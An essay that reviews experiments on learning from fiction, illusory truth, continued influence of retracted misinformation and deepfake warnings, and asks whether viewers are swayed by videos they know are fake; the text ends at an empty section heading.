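People know that novels are made up but still learn from them. In three experiments reported in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories containing correct and incorrect facts about the real world, then take a general knowledge test. Reading the stories led people to give more correct answers and more wrong ones. Participants were aware that they were using the stories, but reading them also increased their belief that they had already known the "facts", even for wrong answers that people rarely gave without reading the story.

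*Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) reports that people picked up errors from stories even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest confidence. *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006) reports that warning readers the stories contained errors didn't help, and neither did using easier stories, which should have left readers more attention for checking. Asking readers to look for errors as they read reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. These warnings were generic, though, and a specific warning about one scene might work better.

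Stories also affect opinions. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, used a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed in the story held beliefs more consistent with it. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference, in experiments with up to 274 participants. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, gave 81 people either a story containing false claims about real-world topics or a control story. The false claims had a large effect on beliefs straight away and a larger one two weeks later.

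One objection is that learning from fiction is usually reasonable. Many people know from films that the British drive on the left. Novelists invent characters and plots but normally keep geography, law and medicine roughly accurate, so a reader who refused to learn anything from fiction would miss a good deal of knowledge to avoid a few errors.

This objection covers some of what a fake video might teach, such as what a town hall looks like or how a council meeting works. It doesn't justify believing in the bribe, which the forger invented. But the same distinction between background and plot limits what the fiction experiments show about fakes. Marsh and her colleagues tested facts in the background of a story. They did not find that readers believed the plot had happened, and people know that the events of a detective novel are made up. If viewers treat a labelled deepfake as they treat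 a novel, they may absorb incidental errors without believing the main event.

Unlike most novels, a deepfake has a real person as its main character. The viewer already knows things about the mayor and can connect a fake scene to that knowledge, which isn't possible with an invented butler. Historical drama would be a closer comparison than the short stories in these experiments.

Absurdity may also help people separate fiction from fact. In *Amazing Stories*, Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014) put correct and false information into realistic and unrealistic stories, and readers of the unrealistic ones used less of the false information. This supports Mercier's side for implausible fakes. It also gives reason to expect that a realistic video with a label will cause more trouble than an absurd one, such as a video of a president on a whale.

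### Evidence that jurors were told to ignore

When a witness says something inadmissible, the judge tells the jury to disregard it, relying on people's ability to set information aside. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. It found that inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts towards the side it favoured, and that the judge's instruction did not eliminate this effect. Jurors may comply better when the judge gives a reason.

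Inadmissible evidence can be true, which weakens the comparison with fakes. A juror who hears an illegally recorded confession has learned something real about the defendant, and the judge asks them to act as if they hadn't. Kassin and Sommers tested this distinction in 1997 with a murder trial and a secretly recorded confession, and found that mock jurors were more willing to disregard evidence if they thought it was unreliable. The jurors largely ignored the recording when the judge excluded it because it was hard to make out, but they were more likely to convict when the judge excluded it because the police had obtained it illegally.

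A fake video is worthless as evidence, so this result counts against the argument that recognising a fake is not the same as discounting it. It also suggests that a warning might work better if it included an explanation of how we know the video is fake. With only a label, viewers could wonder whether someone simply wants them to ignore the video.

If the first argument is right, people who accept that a video is fake should still lean towards its content more than people who haven't seen it when they answer factual questions, such as whether the mayor took a bribe. Clark and Lewandowsky report an effect of this kind. The effect should be larger for plausible content than for absurd content, and smaller when viewers get a convincing explanation or stop to judge the scene for themselves. In Gilbert's version, distraction should also strengthen the effect, but Pantazi and colleagues' results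 give little reason to expect this.

### Influence that doesn't depend on belief

The second argument starts from the observation that people don't always care whether a claim is literally true. Langdon, Helgason, Qiu and Effron (2024), in "It's Not Literally True, But You Get the Gist", distinguish the exact details of a statement from its gist, or general meaning. Someone who knows the details are false may still believe the gist, and so see little wrong with spreading the statement. Their article is a review that builds on earlier experiments by two of them.

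In *It Could Have Been True* (2018), Effron told 2,783 people across three studies that certain political claims were false, such as the claim that Donald Trump's inauguration had drawn a bigger crowd than Barack Obama's. Some participants also considered how the claim could have been true, for instance if the weather had been better. That made them judge the falsehood as less unethical, mainly when it suited their politics, and the change didn't depend on whether they believed it. In *It Might Become True* (2022), Helgason and Effron found something similar with 3,607 people who imagined how a falsehood might come true. Imagining it also made people more inclined to share the falsehood on social media.

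A fake video could show viewers what they would otherwise have to imagine. Someone who already thinks the mayor is corrupt might watch the labelled clip, agree that the events never happened, and still feel that it captures what the mayor is like. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used written claims and explicit prompts to imagine. They also measured how much people tolerated falsehoods, and someone who excuses a fake because they already agree with it may not have changed their mind. Any harm would come from what people share and what they let politicians get away with.

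American politicians have begun to defend artificial videos in similar terms. On 18 October 2025, the day of the "No Kings" protests against him, Trump posted an AI video in which he wears a crown, flies a fighter jet and dumps brown sludge on demonstrators. Even without a label, the video was obviously fake. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, defended it as satire that made a point. If it was satire, its effect didn't depend on anyone believing it, so pointing out that it is fake doesn't counter that effect.

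The other case from that month is harder to classify. During a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, released an advertisement with a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. The fake Schumer grins and repeats "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said those words about the shutdown to the outlet Punchbowl News, but not on camera. The advertisement carried a small notice that it was AI-generated. A committee spokeswoman told critics that AI was here to stay and that campaigns should adapt.

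A viewer who reads the notice and concludes that the video is fake is correct, but the quotation is real. The committee invented the grin, the repetition and the tone of voice, which make Schumer look pleased about other people's hardship. A viewer would find it difficult to state these details as a claim and then reject them. The notice doesn't identify which parts are false, and even a careful viewer might keep the impression along with the quotation.

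If the second argument is right, asking people whether the event happened will miss most of the effect. People who recognised the fake should answer that question much like people who never saw it, but differ from them in how warmly they feel towards the target, how readily they would share the clip or how harshly they judge whoever made it. People who already dislike the target should be the most tolerant of the fake. Absurdity should do little to weaken the effect, because a caricature can still convey the gist, and a clearer label should make little difference to viewers who never thought the scene was real.

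## Whether repetition makes absurd claims more believable

People repost popular fakes and news programmes replay them to debunk them, so one person may see the same clip many times. Mercier's account of plausibility checking implies that repetition shouldn't make an absurd fake more believable, because the viewer has the same reason to reject it every time. The illusory truth effect, in which repeated claims seem truer, gives a reason to doubt this. For decades, most psychologists assumed the effect didn't extend to claims people knew to be false. More recently, they have tested it on claims that contradict common knowledge, and on claims as silly as "The Earth is a perfect square".

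### How the experiments work

*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes the usual experiment, which has two phases. In the exposure phase, participants read a list of statements and do some task with them, often rating how interesting each one is. In the judgement phase, they see those statements again, mixed with new ones, and rate how true each one is. Researchers usually swap the lists between participants, so that a statement one person has seen before is new to another. The effect is the average truth rating of the repeated statements minus that of the new ones, which serve as a no-exposure baseline.

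*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) cites a 2010 meta-analysis that estimated the effect size at d = 0.53. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* reports that researchers have since found the effect for rumours, opinions, product claims, health information and fake news, as well as trivia.

Believing a repeated claim a little more can be sensible. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to show that doing so makes beliefs more accurate if the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. That condition doesn't hold when someone sees the same fake for the fifth time, because the fifth viewing adds no evidence to the first four.

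### Whether people consult their knowledge first

The 2010 meta-analysis concluded that repetition makes only ambiguous statements more believable, because people judge other statements by what they know. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested this with statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Repetition made such statements seem truer even when people knew the correct answer.

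To explain how, they compared two models of what happens when someone judges a statement. For a false statement, let K be the probability that the person uses what they know, F the probability that they rely on fluency and answer "true", and G the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. If people consult their knowledge first, fluency matters only when knowledge fails them:

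P(true) = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

If fluency comes first, people use their knowledge only when the statement doesn't feel familiar and easy, or when they discount that feeling:

P(true) = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose that K is 0.9 and G is 0.4, and that repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. The share of "true" answers rises from 4.6 to 5.8 per cent in the knowledge-first model, and from 13.6 to 32.8 per cent in the fluency-first model. The models differ most when everyone knows the claim is false, so that K is 1. The share of "true" answers is then zero in the knowledge-first model, however often people have seen the claim, and F in the fluency-first model.

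In both of their experiments, the fluency-first model fitted the answers well and the knowledge-first model didn't. According to Heck and Schmidt, fluency makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones in the fluency-first model, whereas in the knowledge-first model it only biases the answers of people who lack the relevant knowledge.

Shechter and Klauer (2025) challenge this result in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*. They point out that the original knowledge-first model can't separate fluency (F) from guessing (G), since an F of 0.2 with a G of 0.5 gives the same prediction as an F of 0.5 with a G of 0.2. They also object that the model used the same knowledge value (K) for true and false statements. Recognising a falsehood takes an extra step, because a person has to recall the right answer and then notice that the statement contradicts it.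 After they corrected both problems, the two models did about equally well on seven existing datasets.

They then ran an experiment to distinguish between the models. They used 120 sets of three statements on the same topic: a true one and a plausible false one from earlier research, and an implausible false one that they added. The 198 participants rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged 120 as true or false. Repetition had the largest effect on true statements (d = 0.37), followed by plausible falsehoods (0.25) and implausible ones (0.17). The knowledge-first model fitted these answers and the fluency-first model didn't, even when the researchers allowed fluency to work differently for implausible statements.

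Absurd statements provide a good test because the fluency-first formula can never give a result below F. If only 2 per cent of people call a repeated absurd claim true, F can't be above 0.02 for that claim, which is much too low to explain the usual effect on ordinary trivia.

Shechter and Klauer's second experiment is less persuasive. They gave 126 students in Germany a helpful or an irrelevant hint before each statement. A helpful hint for "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", for example, was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. The hints made people more accurate but didn't change the size of the repetition effect. The knowledge-first model again did better, but it fit the data poorly.

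Knowledge probably limits how much repetition increases belief in absurd claims, which supports Mercier's view. But even in the experiment that best fits his view, a single repetition made implausible falsehoods slightly more believable.

### The square Earth

In 2018, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand tested absurd claims, including "The Earth is a perfect square" and the claim that an elephant weighs less than an ant. Seeing a claim beforehand did not change how accurate participants thought it was.

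Fazio, Rand and Pennycook replied in 2019 that the effect might exist but be invisible. Suppose each person has some inner sense of how true a claim is, and answers "true" when it passes a threshold. Across people, this inner sense follows a bell curve. If repetition shifts the whole curve by 0.3 standard deviations, the visible result depends on where the claim started:

- A middling claim, centred on the threshold, goes from 50 to 62 per cent "true" answers.
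- A claim that starts 2.5 standard deviations below the threshold goes from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent.

Repetition changes how true the claim seems to people by the same amount in both cases. But if 250 people see the absurd claim twice and another 250 see it once, the first group will give about two more "true" answers, a difference a researcher could easily mistake for chance.

In one study, 503 people judged whether 80 statements, ranging from obviously false to obviously true, were true. They had already read half of the statements once. Overall, participants called 52 per cent of the repeated statements true, compared with 48 per cent of the new ones. The effect was largest for statements that about half of people believed and shrank towards both extremes, as would be expected if repetition shifted people's underlying sense of truth by the same amount for every statement.

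That pattern is weak evidence because other explanations predict something similar. For example, repetition might really have more influence on ambiguous claims. In *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) simulated data with that difference and found that the 2019 test would often have missed it. They then fitted four versions of the theory directly to the 2019 data and a second dataset. The shift from repetition was equal for all claims in one version, and in the others it grew with plausibility, shrank with it or peaked in the middle.

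The equal shift came out well ahead in both datasets. In the second dataset, this held whatever reasonable assumptions the researchers made beforehand about the size of the effect. In the 2019 data, it depended on those assumptions. When the researchers gave all four versions the same starting assumptions, instead of adjusting them so that each version predicted a similar average effect, the equal shift was barely ahead of the version that peaked in the middle, and under one set of assumptions it fell behind.

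Converted to standard deviations, their estimates are about 0.14 in the 2019 data and 0.32 in the second dataset, so a shift of 0.3 is close to the higher estimate. With a shift of 0.14, the absurd claim would go from 0.6 to only 0.9 per cent.

The claim that repetition affects all statements equally depends partly on how belief is measured. Nobody can observe the inner scale of belief, and Aktepe and Heck note that no experiment can establish the exact shape of the curve that turns inner belief into answers. With a different curve, the same data would imply a larger inner shift for absurd claims than for middling ones. The number of people who call a claim true doesn't depend on the choice of curve, and repetition raises that number very little for absurd claims.

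The 2019 analysis also averaged across people. When 5 per cent of people call a statement true, almost everyone may find it absurd while a few are unsure. If repetition increased belief only among those few, the average would still rise. The result may therefore not apply to people who recognise a fake.

### Five repetitions and a finer scale

A finer scale might detect a small change that a true-or-false question could miss. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022) used a finer scale in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* and showed the statements more often.

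The experiment used the 16 least plausible statements from the 2019 study, each rated as true by no more than 20 per cent of people. These included "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" and a claim that Benjamin Franklin lived for 150 years. Online participants in the United States saw eight of the statements five times each, in random order, and rated how interesting they were. Immediately afterwards, they rated all 16 on a scale from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). The analysis covered 232 people.

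On average, participants firmly rejected both new and repeated statements, but they rejected the repeated ones slightly less firmly. New statements averaged −43.6 and repeated ones −41.2, a difference of 2.4 points (d = 0.28, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.40) that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The average hides a good deal of variation:

| Ratings after repetition | People | New statements | Repeated statements |
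|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 122 (53%) | −43.9 | −36.3 |
| The same | 45 (19%) | −49.7 | −49.7 |
| Lower | 65 (28%) | −38.7 | −44.5 |

Lacassagne and colleagues suggest that some participants may have taken familiarity as a sign of falsehood. They cite a 2020 study by Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach in which people were more likely to think that a statement had served as fake news on social media if they had seen it before. Similarly, someone who sees the president on the whale for the fifth time could easily recognize it as a famous fake.

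But the table isn't good evidence that repetition made 65 people more sceptical. Each person's average covers only eight statements, so rating a single statement 0 instead of −50 moves it by more than six points. Anyone who found one of the new statements plausible would probably land in the "lower" group, whatever repetition did. Consistent with this, that group rated the new statements higher than the other two groups did. The size of the increase among the 122 is unreliable for the same reason. But chance doesn't easily explain why the first group is nearly twice as large as the third, since the two should be about equal if repetition had no effect.

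The study changed two things at once, so we can't tell whether the effect came from the five repetitions or the finer scale. Shechter and Klauer later found a small effect with one repetition and a true-or-false question, although their implausible statements may have been less extreme. The 16 statements in the 2022 study also varied in absurdity. Hardly anyone is unsure about the shape of the Earth, but someone who knows little about Benjamin Franklin might be unsure how long he lived.

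### Whether so small a shift matters

Repetition raised the average rating by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, which is too little to convince anyone that the Earth is square. Participants weren't asked to treat the scale as a probability, but if we read it that way, the average claim went from about a 6 per cent chance of being true to about 9 per cent. The 45 people whose ratings didn't change gave almost every statement the lowest possible score, even after five repetitions. People who are certain that a claim is false, such as the claim that the president has ridden a whale, are probably most like this group.

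Even a small effect could matter across a large audience. If repetition raises the share of people who accept an absurd claim from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, that is nearly 8,000 more people for every million who see it. But at such low levels, some of the people who answer "true" are joking or have misread the question. A person can also rate a claim slightly higher without believing it enough to change what they do, and Lacassagne and colleagues measured only the ratings.

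The shift may matter more for absurd claims that some people already take seriously. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, tested conspiracy theories, which are often similar in content to political fakes. An earlier study had found that repetition had about four times as much effect on trivia as on conspiracy claims, but its conspiracy claims were less plausible to begin with. Bowes and Fazio therefore paired each conspiracy claim with an equally implausible piece of false trivia. For example, they paired the claim that vaccines contain tiny mind-control devices with the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land. People in earlier tests had rated both at about 1.6 on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

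Among 296 US adults, one repetition raised the average rating of conspiracy claims from 2.83 to 2.91 (d = 0.18) and that of trivia from 2.80 to 2.95 (d = 0.26). Bowes and Fazio conclude that repetition affects both kinds of claim similarly, but the effect on conspiracy claims could still be weaker. Ratings of conspiracy claims rose only about half as much as those of trivia, and by Bowes and Fazio's own calculation the study had a 41 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. The study does show that repetition affects conspiracy claims too, even though they matter more than trivia to the people judging them.

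Repetition can increase belief in a plausible fake much more than in an absurd one. If half of viewers think that the mayor in the hypothetical video took a bribe, the shift of 0.3 that barely increases belief in a square Earth would persuade another 12 per cent of viewers. But all of these experiments used written statements. A video can become familiar for reasons that have little to do with its message, such as its music or a joke, and it isn't obvious that this kind of familiarity makes the event seem more likely. The figures are therefore a guide to which fakes should gain most from repetition, but they can't be used to predict how much a particular video would gain.

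### How much further repetitions add

Fazio, Rand and Pennycook concluded that even highly implausible statements will seem more plausible with enough repetition. Whether this is worrying depends on how quickly the gains in plausibility shrink.

Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. The statements were all true and plausible but little known, such as "a giraffe's gestation period is 425 days." A week later, participants rated these and new statements from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

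| Earlier showings | First experiment (51 people) | Second experiment (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

A single showing produced about half the increase that 27 showings did. Hassan and Barber found no statistically significant gains beyond nine showings. Both samples were small, and about two thirds of the people who signed up dropped out or failed attention checks, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but the gains clearly shrink quickly.

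If absurd claims follow the same pattern, repetition alone would probably leave nearly everyone unconvinced. Suppose one showing shifts belief by 0.3 standard deviations and 27 showings shift it by twice as much. The claim that started with 0.6 per cent "true" answers would then reach about 2.9 per cent. This is a rough calculation, because nobody in these experiments saw absurd claims 27 times.

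The effect did last a week, which makes it more relevant to what people see online than an immediate effect would be. People outside a laboratory may also react against repetition. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview repeated the same claim about microcredit up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect the speaker was trying to persuade them, which reduced their belief. Viewers of a foefake know from the start that someone is trying to persuade them, so a campaign that keeps reposting one may gain less than the trivia experiments suggest.

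### What warnings and accuracy checks can do

Most participants in these experiments got no warning that a particular statement was false. A viewer who recognises a fake is in a similar position to someone who has been warned, so it matters whether the illusory truth effect persists after a warning.

A generic warning seems to reduce the effect of repetition on belief. According to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, the effect is much larger when researchers don't tell participants how many of the statements in the exposure phase are true and how many are false. Part of the effect in the laboratory may therefore come from participants reasonably assuming that a researcher wouldn't show them a list of falsehoods.

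Specific warnings seem to help less. In a 2018 study, Unkelbach and Greifeneder gave participants advice on whether each statement was true or false, and told them how reliable the adviser was. People followed the advice more when they thought the adviser was more reliable, but repetition raised their truth ratings by about the same amount whether the adviser was said to be right half the time or always. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand likewise found that repetition made fake-news headlines more believable even when a tag cast doubt on them.

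This suggests that a label lowers belief but does not stop repetition from raising it again. Suppose a label on the bribe video cuts the share of viewers who believe the bribe happened from 50 to 16 per cent. If repetition still shifts belief by 0.3 standard deviations, that share rises to 24 per cent. The label still lowers belief far more than repetition raises it, but viewers who keep seeing the labelled clip lose some of the label's benefit.

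Researchers disagree about whether distrust of the source removes the effect. Simon and Altay say it does, citing the finding that repeating Trump's false statements made Democrats believe them less. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which the effect persisted even though researchers had told participants the source was unreliable. Both could be right, because Democrats had spent years forming their opinion of Trump, whereas the experiments' participants had only a researcher's warning, which they may have forgotten by the time they rated the statements.

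The most promising remedy is to make people judge whether a claim is true when they first see it. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, found that people who did this didn't show the illusory truth effect, even after a delay, provided they had the knowledge to judge the statements. Judging statements on first sight also helped in the glark experiment by Gilbert and colleagues.

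Anyone who sees an absurd video and thinks "that's fake" has used what they know to judge whether it is real. Most illusory truth experiments instead ask people to rate how interesting statements are, which draws their attention away from whether the statements are true. Lacassagne and colleagues did this too, although most of their participants must have noticed that the statements were silly. The 2.4-point effect they found may therefore overstate how much repetition increases belief in an absurd fake that a viewer has consciously rejected.

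Stopping to ask whether the bribe video is accurate, however, may not protect viewers, because they don't know anything about the mayor's finances. They have only the label to go on, and Unkelbach and Greifeneder's results suggest that repetition has an effect even when people have advice they trust.

### Repetition and moral judgement

Repetition can also change how people judge something without making them believe it. Bowes and Fazio mention two studies of repetition's effect on moral judgment. Effron and Raj (2020) found that people thought it less unethical to share fake-news headlines they had already seen, even when the headlines were labeled false. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) found, in a more natural setting than the laboratory, that when people repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing, the descriptions seemed truer but the wrongdoing seemed less unethical.

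The first of these findings supports the argument that a fake can influence people who don't believe it. People only had to have seen the headline before, whereas in the experiments on imagining how a falsehood could have been true, they had to think of a justification. One possible explanation is that the outrage wears off, as responses to repeated stimuli tend to. If so, knowing that a video is fake would offer little protection, because a viewer can get used to a fake as easily as to anything else. An absurd video of a politician dumping sludge on protesters may shock a viewer the first time and seem like ordinary campaigning the tenth, even though the viewer never thought it was real.

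Repetition may both hurt and help the person shown in a fake. Someone who repeatedly sees the mayor take the envelope may find the bribe slightly more likely but also slightly less outrageous, so a survey that measured only overall opinion of the mayor could miss both changes. People who make and share fakes face no such trade-off, because each repetition may make sharing the next fake seem a little more acceptable.

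## Whether a video labelled as fake still affects judgement

A video labelled as fake may influence people who see it only once. Researchers who test deepfake warnings generally expect something like the continued influence effect, which psychologists had already studied by retracting part of a written report.

### The warehouse fire

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert's 1994 experiment became the model for many later ones. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) describe it in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*. American psychology students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire, as if they were reading a newspaper. The messages said that a short circuit in the wiring of a closet might have started the fire. One group also read that the closet had contained gas cylinders and cans of oil paint, and later that it had actually been empty. A control group read from the start that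 it was empty.

Both groups remembered the text about equally well. But when they explained the fire, the students who had read about the paint and gas mentioned them more often than the control group did. The effect was very large (d = 1.52).

Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers and found a smaller effect. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which relied on the paint and gas. Someone with no preference would give these answers 15 of the 60 points. The control group gave them 15.8 and the other group 21.7 (d = 0.69, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 1.29).

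Laurent and colleagues also discuss two experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers in which the control group read a different message, saying that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders had been empty. Both groups then used the paint and gas equally often in their explanations. Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that merely mentioning the materials had influenced the control group. Laurent and colleagues reply that the correction may have worked. If Connor Desai and Reimers are right, a news report that the mayor's bribe video is fake could make even readers who never saw the video suspect a bribe.

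### Why people keep using a retracted claim

The usual explanation is that people build a mental model of an event as they read about it, and a retraction can leave a gap in that model. If there was no paint in the closet, the reader no longer knows why the fire was so fierce. People seem to prefer a discredited explanation to none. Johnson and Seifert found that readers kept using discredited information when it supplied a cause, but not when the text mentioned it only in passing.

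People can also keep blaming someone after a retraction. *The continued influence effect and situation models* gives the example of a story in which a waterworks closes because of dead fish. Readers are first told that a company dumped toxic chemicals, then that there is no evidence against it, but they still tend to agree that the company should take responsibility.

Another explanation is that the claim and the correction compete in memory. The claim comes to mind automatically, but recalling the correction takes effort. This should matter most when time has passed or the correction was easy to miss.

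If the gap explanation is right, some fakes will be harder to dismiss than others. Suppose money is missing from a town's accounts and a fake video shows the mayor taking an envelope. The video explains where the money went, and labelling it as fake leaves the loss unexplained, which gives viewers a reason to keep relying on it. They have no such reason if no money is missing, or if the video shows a president riding a whale, because the label then leaves nothing unexplained.

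The timing also differs, because readers of the warehouse story believed the claim before they learned it was wrong. Someone who reads a label before watching the video has no false belief to give up, which should make the fake easier to ignore.

### Warnings in advance

One experiment tested whether a warning beforehand could prevent the continued influence effect. It used 125 psychology students and a story about a minibus crash. An early message said the passengers were elderly people returning to their nursing home. For most of the students, a later message said they weren't. The researchers then counted how many of each student's 20 answers relied on the passengers being old.

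| What the students read | Answers relying on the false claim |
|---|---|
| The claim, with no retraction | 5.06 |
| The claim and a retraction | 4.04 |
| The same, after a reminder that the media don't always check facts | 3.36 |
| The same, after an explanation of the continued influence effect | 2.12 |
| The claim and a retraction saying who the passengers really were (college hockey players) | 2.22 |

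Explaining the effect in advance helped about as much as filling the gap. Combining the two in a second experiment reduced the average to 1.04, but 17 of the 42 students in that group still relied on the false claim at least once. No one who had read about hockey players from the start did so.

The explanation that worked so well taught students about a weakness in their own reasoning, with examples, but didn't tell them which message would turn out to be false. A label on a video identifies the false item without explaining the weakness. None of the deepfake experiments described below combined the two.

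### How large the effect usually is

*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections did not quite eliminate the influence of false information. The remaining correlation was 0.05 (d of about 0.1), which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, or when the correction came late.

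The effect may be larger in some cases than this small average suggests, because the studies used very different claims and corrections. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, argues that such averages shouldn't be taken at face value, partly because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. Researchers also disagree about what the averages show. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, dispute a 75-study meta-analysis which concluded that attempts to correct false claims about science mostly fail.

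By Walter and Tukachinsky's criteria, a warning shown just before a single viewing should work well, because there is no delay or repetition. If a labelled deepfake still has a large influence under those conditions, either video is unusually hard to discount or the experiments are also measuring something else.

### Confessions flagged as deepfakes

In November 2022, Clark and Lewandowsky showed Americans a one-minute clip, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which a local official called John Carter admits to taking a bribe. Carter is fictional, and the researchers made the clip by filming one actor and replacing his face with another's. Before the clip, viewers read a notice that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with an explanation of what a deepfake is.

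The 75 people who saw the warning and the deepfake rated Carter's guilt at 0.87 on average, close to "maybe yes" on a scale from −3 to +3. The 100 people who saw the control clip, in which noise drowned out the confession, averaged −0.40, a large difference (d = 0.96). Only ten of the 75 gave the warning as their sole reason for answering "not guilty" or "impossible to say".

Some warned viewers may have doubted the warning, but of the 52 who said they thought the clip was fake, 28 (54 per cent) still judged Carter guilty and cited its contents to explain their answer. In the control group, 12 per cent did so.

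The second experiment, in April 2023, used the same clip with 275 Americans and added a group who watched it without a warning, so it can show how much of the effect a warning removes.

| What people saw | Carter is guilty | The video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Control clip | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake, generic warning | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 |

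Without a warning, the deepfake raised ratings of guilt by 2.43 points, from −0.29 to 2.14. The specific warning lowered them by 1.52 points:

share removed = (2.14 − 0.62) / (2.14 + 0.29) = 1.52 / 2.43 = 63 per cent

The remaining 0.91 points correspond to a d of 0.60. The 63 per cent is a rough estimate because only 34 people saw the deepfake with a specific warning. The published test result implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.6 points for the remaining gap. Even if we ignore the uncertainty in the 2.43 points, the warning could have removed between about a third and about nine tenths of the effect.

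Surprisingly, the generic warning reduced ratings of guilt almost as much as the specific warning did, even though it didn't make people any more likely to think this video was a deepfake. People who watched a genuine recording also gave lower ratings of guilt after either warning, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use these warnings widely. If the specific warning worked by convincing people that the clip was fake, it should have had a clearly larger effect than the generic one. Perhaps both warnings mainly made people more cautious about condemning someone on the basis of a video. However, the groups were too small to rule out a moderate advantage for the specific warning.

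For their third experiment, in September 2024, Clark and Lewandowsky recruited 223 people in Britain and used a less serious offence. A fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, tells her followers that someone saw her eating a burger. This time the researchers generated the whole deepfake with AI, from a three-minute recording of an actor telling an unrelated story. Among viewers of the deepfake who got no warning, 88 per cent thought Amelia had been seen eating the burger and based this on the video, compared with 56 per cent of those who got a specific warning.

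Warned viewers rated the claim at 1.04 on average, compared with 2.00 for people who watched a genuine recording without a warning. This experiment had no group who never saw the video, so it can't show how much influence remained. If such a group would have averaged zero, the warning removed 48 per cent of the effect, measured against the genuine recording. If they would have averaged 0.5, because they suspect influencers of hypocrisy, it removed 64 per cent.

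### Viewers who accepted the warning

Clark and Lewandowsky's most important claim is that the video influenced even people who knew it was fake. The table compares those people with the other warned viewers of the same deepfake, whose averages can be calculated from the published figures. For the second experiment, the table includes people who saw either kind of warning.

| Experiment | Thought it was fake | Their rating of guilt | Rating by other warned viewers | Control group | Relied on the video despite thinking it fake |
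|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, first | 52 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.40 | 54% |
| Bribe, second | 47 | 0.43 | 1.11 | −0.29 | 45% |
| Vegan influencer | 30 | 0.67 | 1.60 | none | 50% |

In all three experiments, about half of the people who thought the video was fake still based their judgement on it. This contradicts the prediction that any influence a labelled video still has should come from viewers who missed or doubted the label.

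Clark and Lewandowsky counted anyone who answered "maybe", "probably" or "definitely" as thinking the video was fake. Someone who is only fairly sure can reasonably give the video some weight. The control group's ratings suggest that people without evidence thought Carter's guilt slightly less likely than not. Suppose a viewer starts at 45 per cent, is 70 per cent sure that the confession is fake, and would take a genuine confession as proof. That viewer should then put the chance of guilt at 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 100, or about 62 per cent, and could reasonably answer "maybe yes". Separate results for people who answered "definitely" would be a better test.

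However, reasonable doubt doesn't explain the first experiment very well. If people were weighing the chance that the video was real, warned viewers who thought it was fake should have rated Carter less guilty than the other warned viewers did, but the two groups gave the same average rating. The expected difference did appear in the other two experiments.

Comparing only the people who accepted the warning with the control group may understate the video's influence, because those people may have been more sceptical to begin with, and sceptical people would probably have given lower ratings of guilt anyway. The main comparison, between everyone who got the warning and everyone in the control group, doesn't depend on who accepted it.

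Another kind of selection could exaggerate the effect. The analysis of the bribe experiments excluded viewers of the confession who didn't know where Carter said the money was hidden. Someone who read the warning and stopped listening would fail this check, even though the warning should make people ignore the video. In the first experiment, 29 people failed an attention check. Even if all 29 had seen the warning and would have rated Carter's guilt as low as the control group did, the warned viewers' average would have fallen only from 0.87 to about 0.5, still 0.9 points above the control group.

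### An accusation from a fake witness

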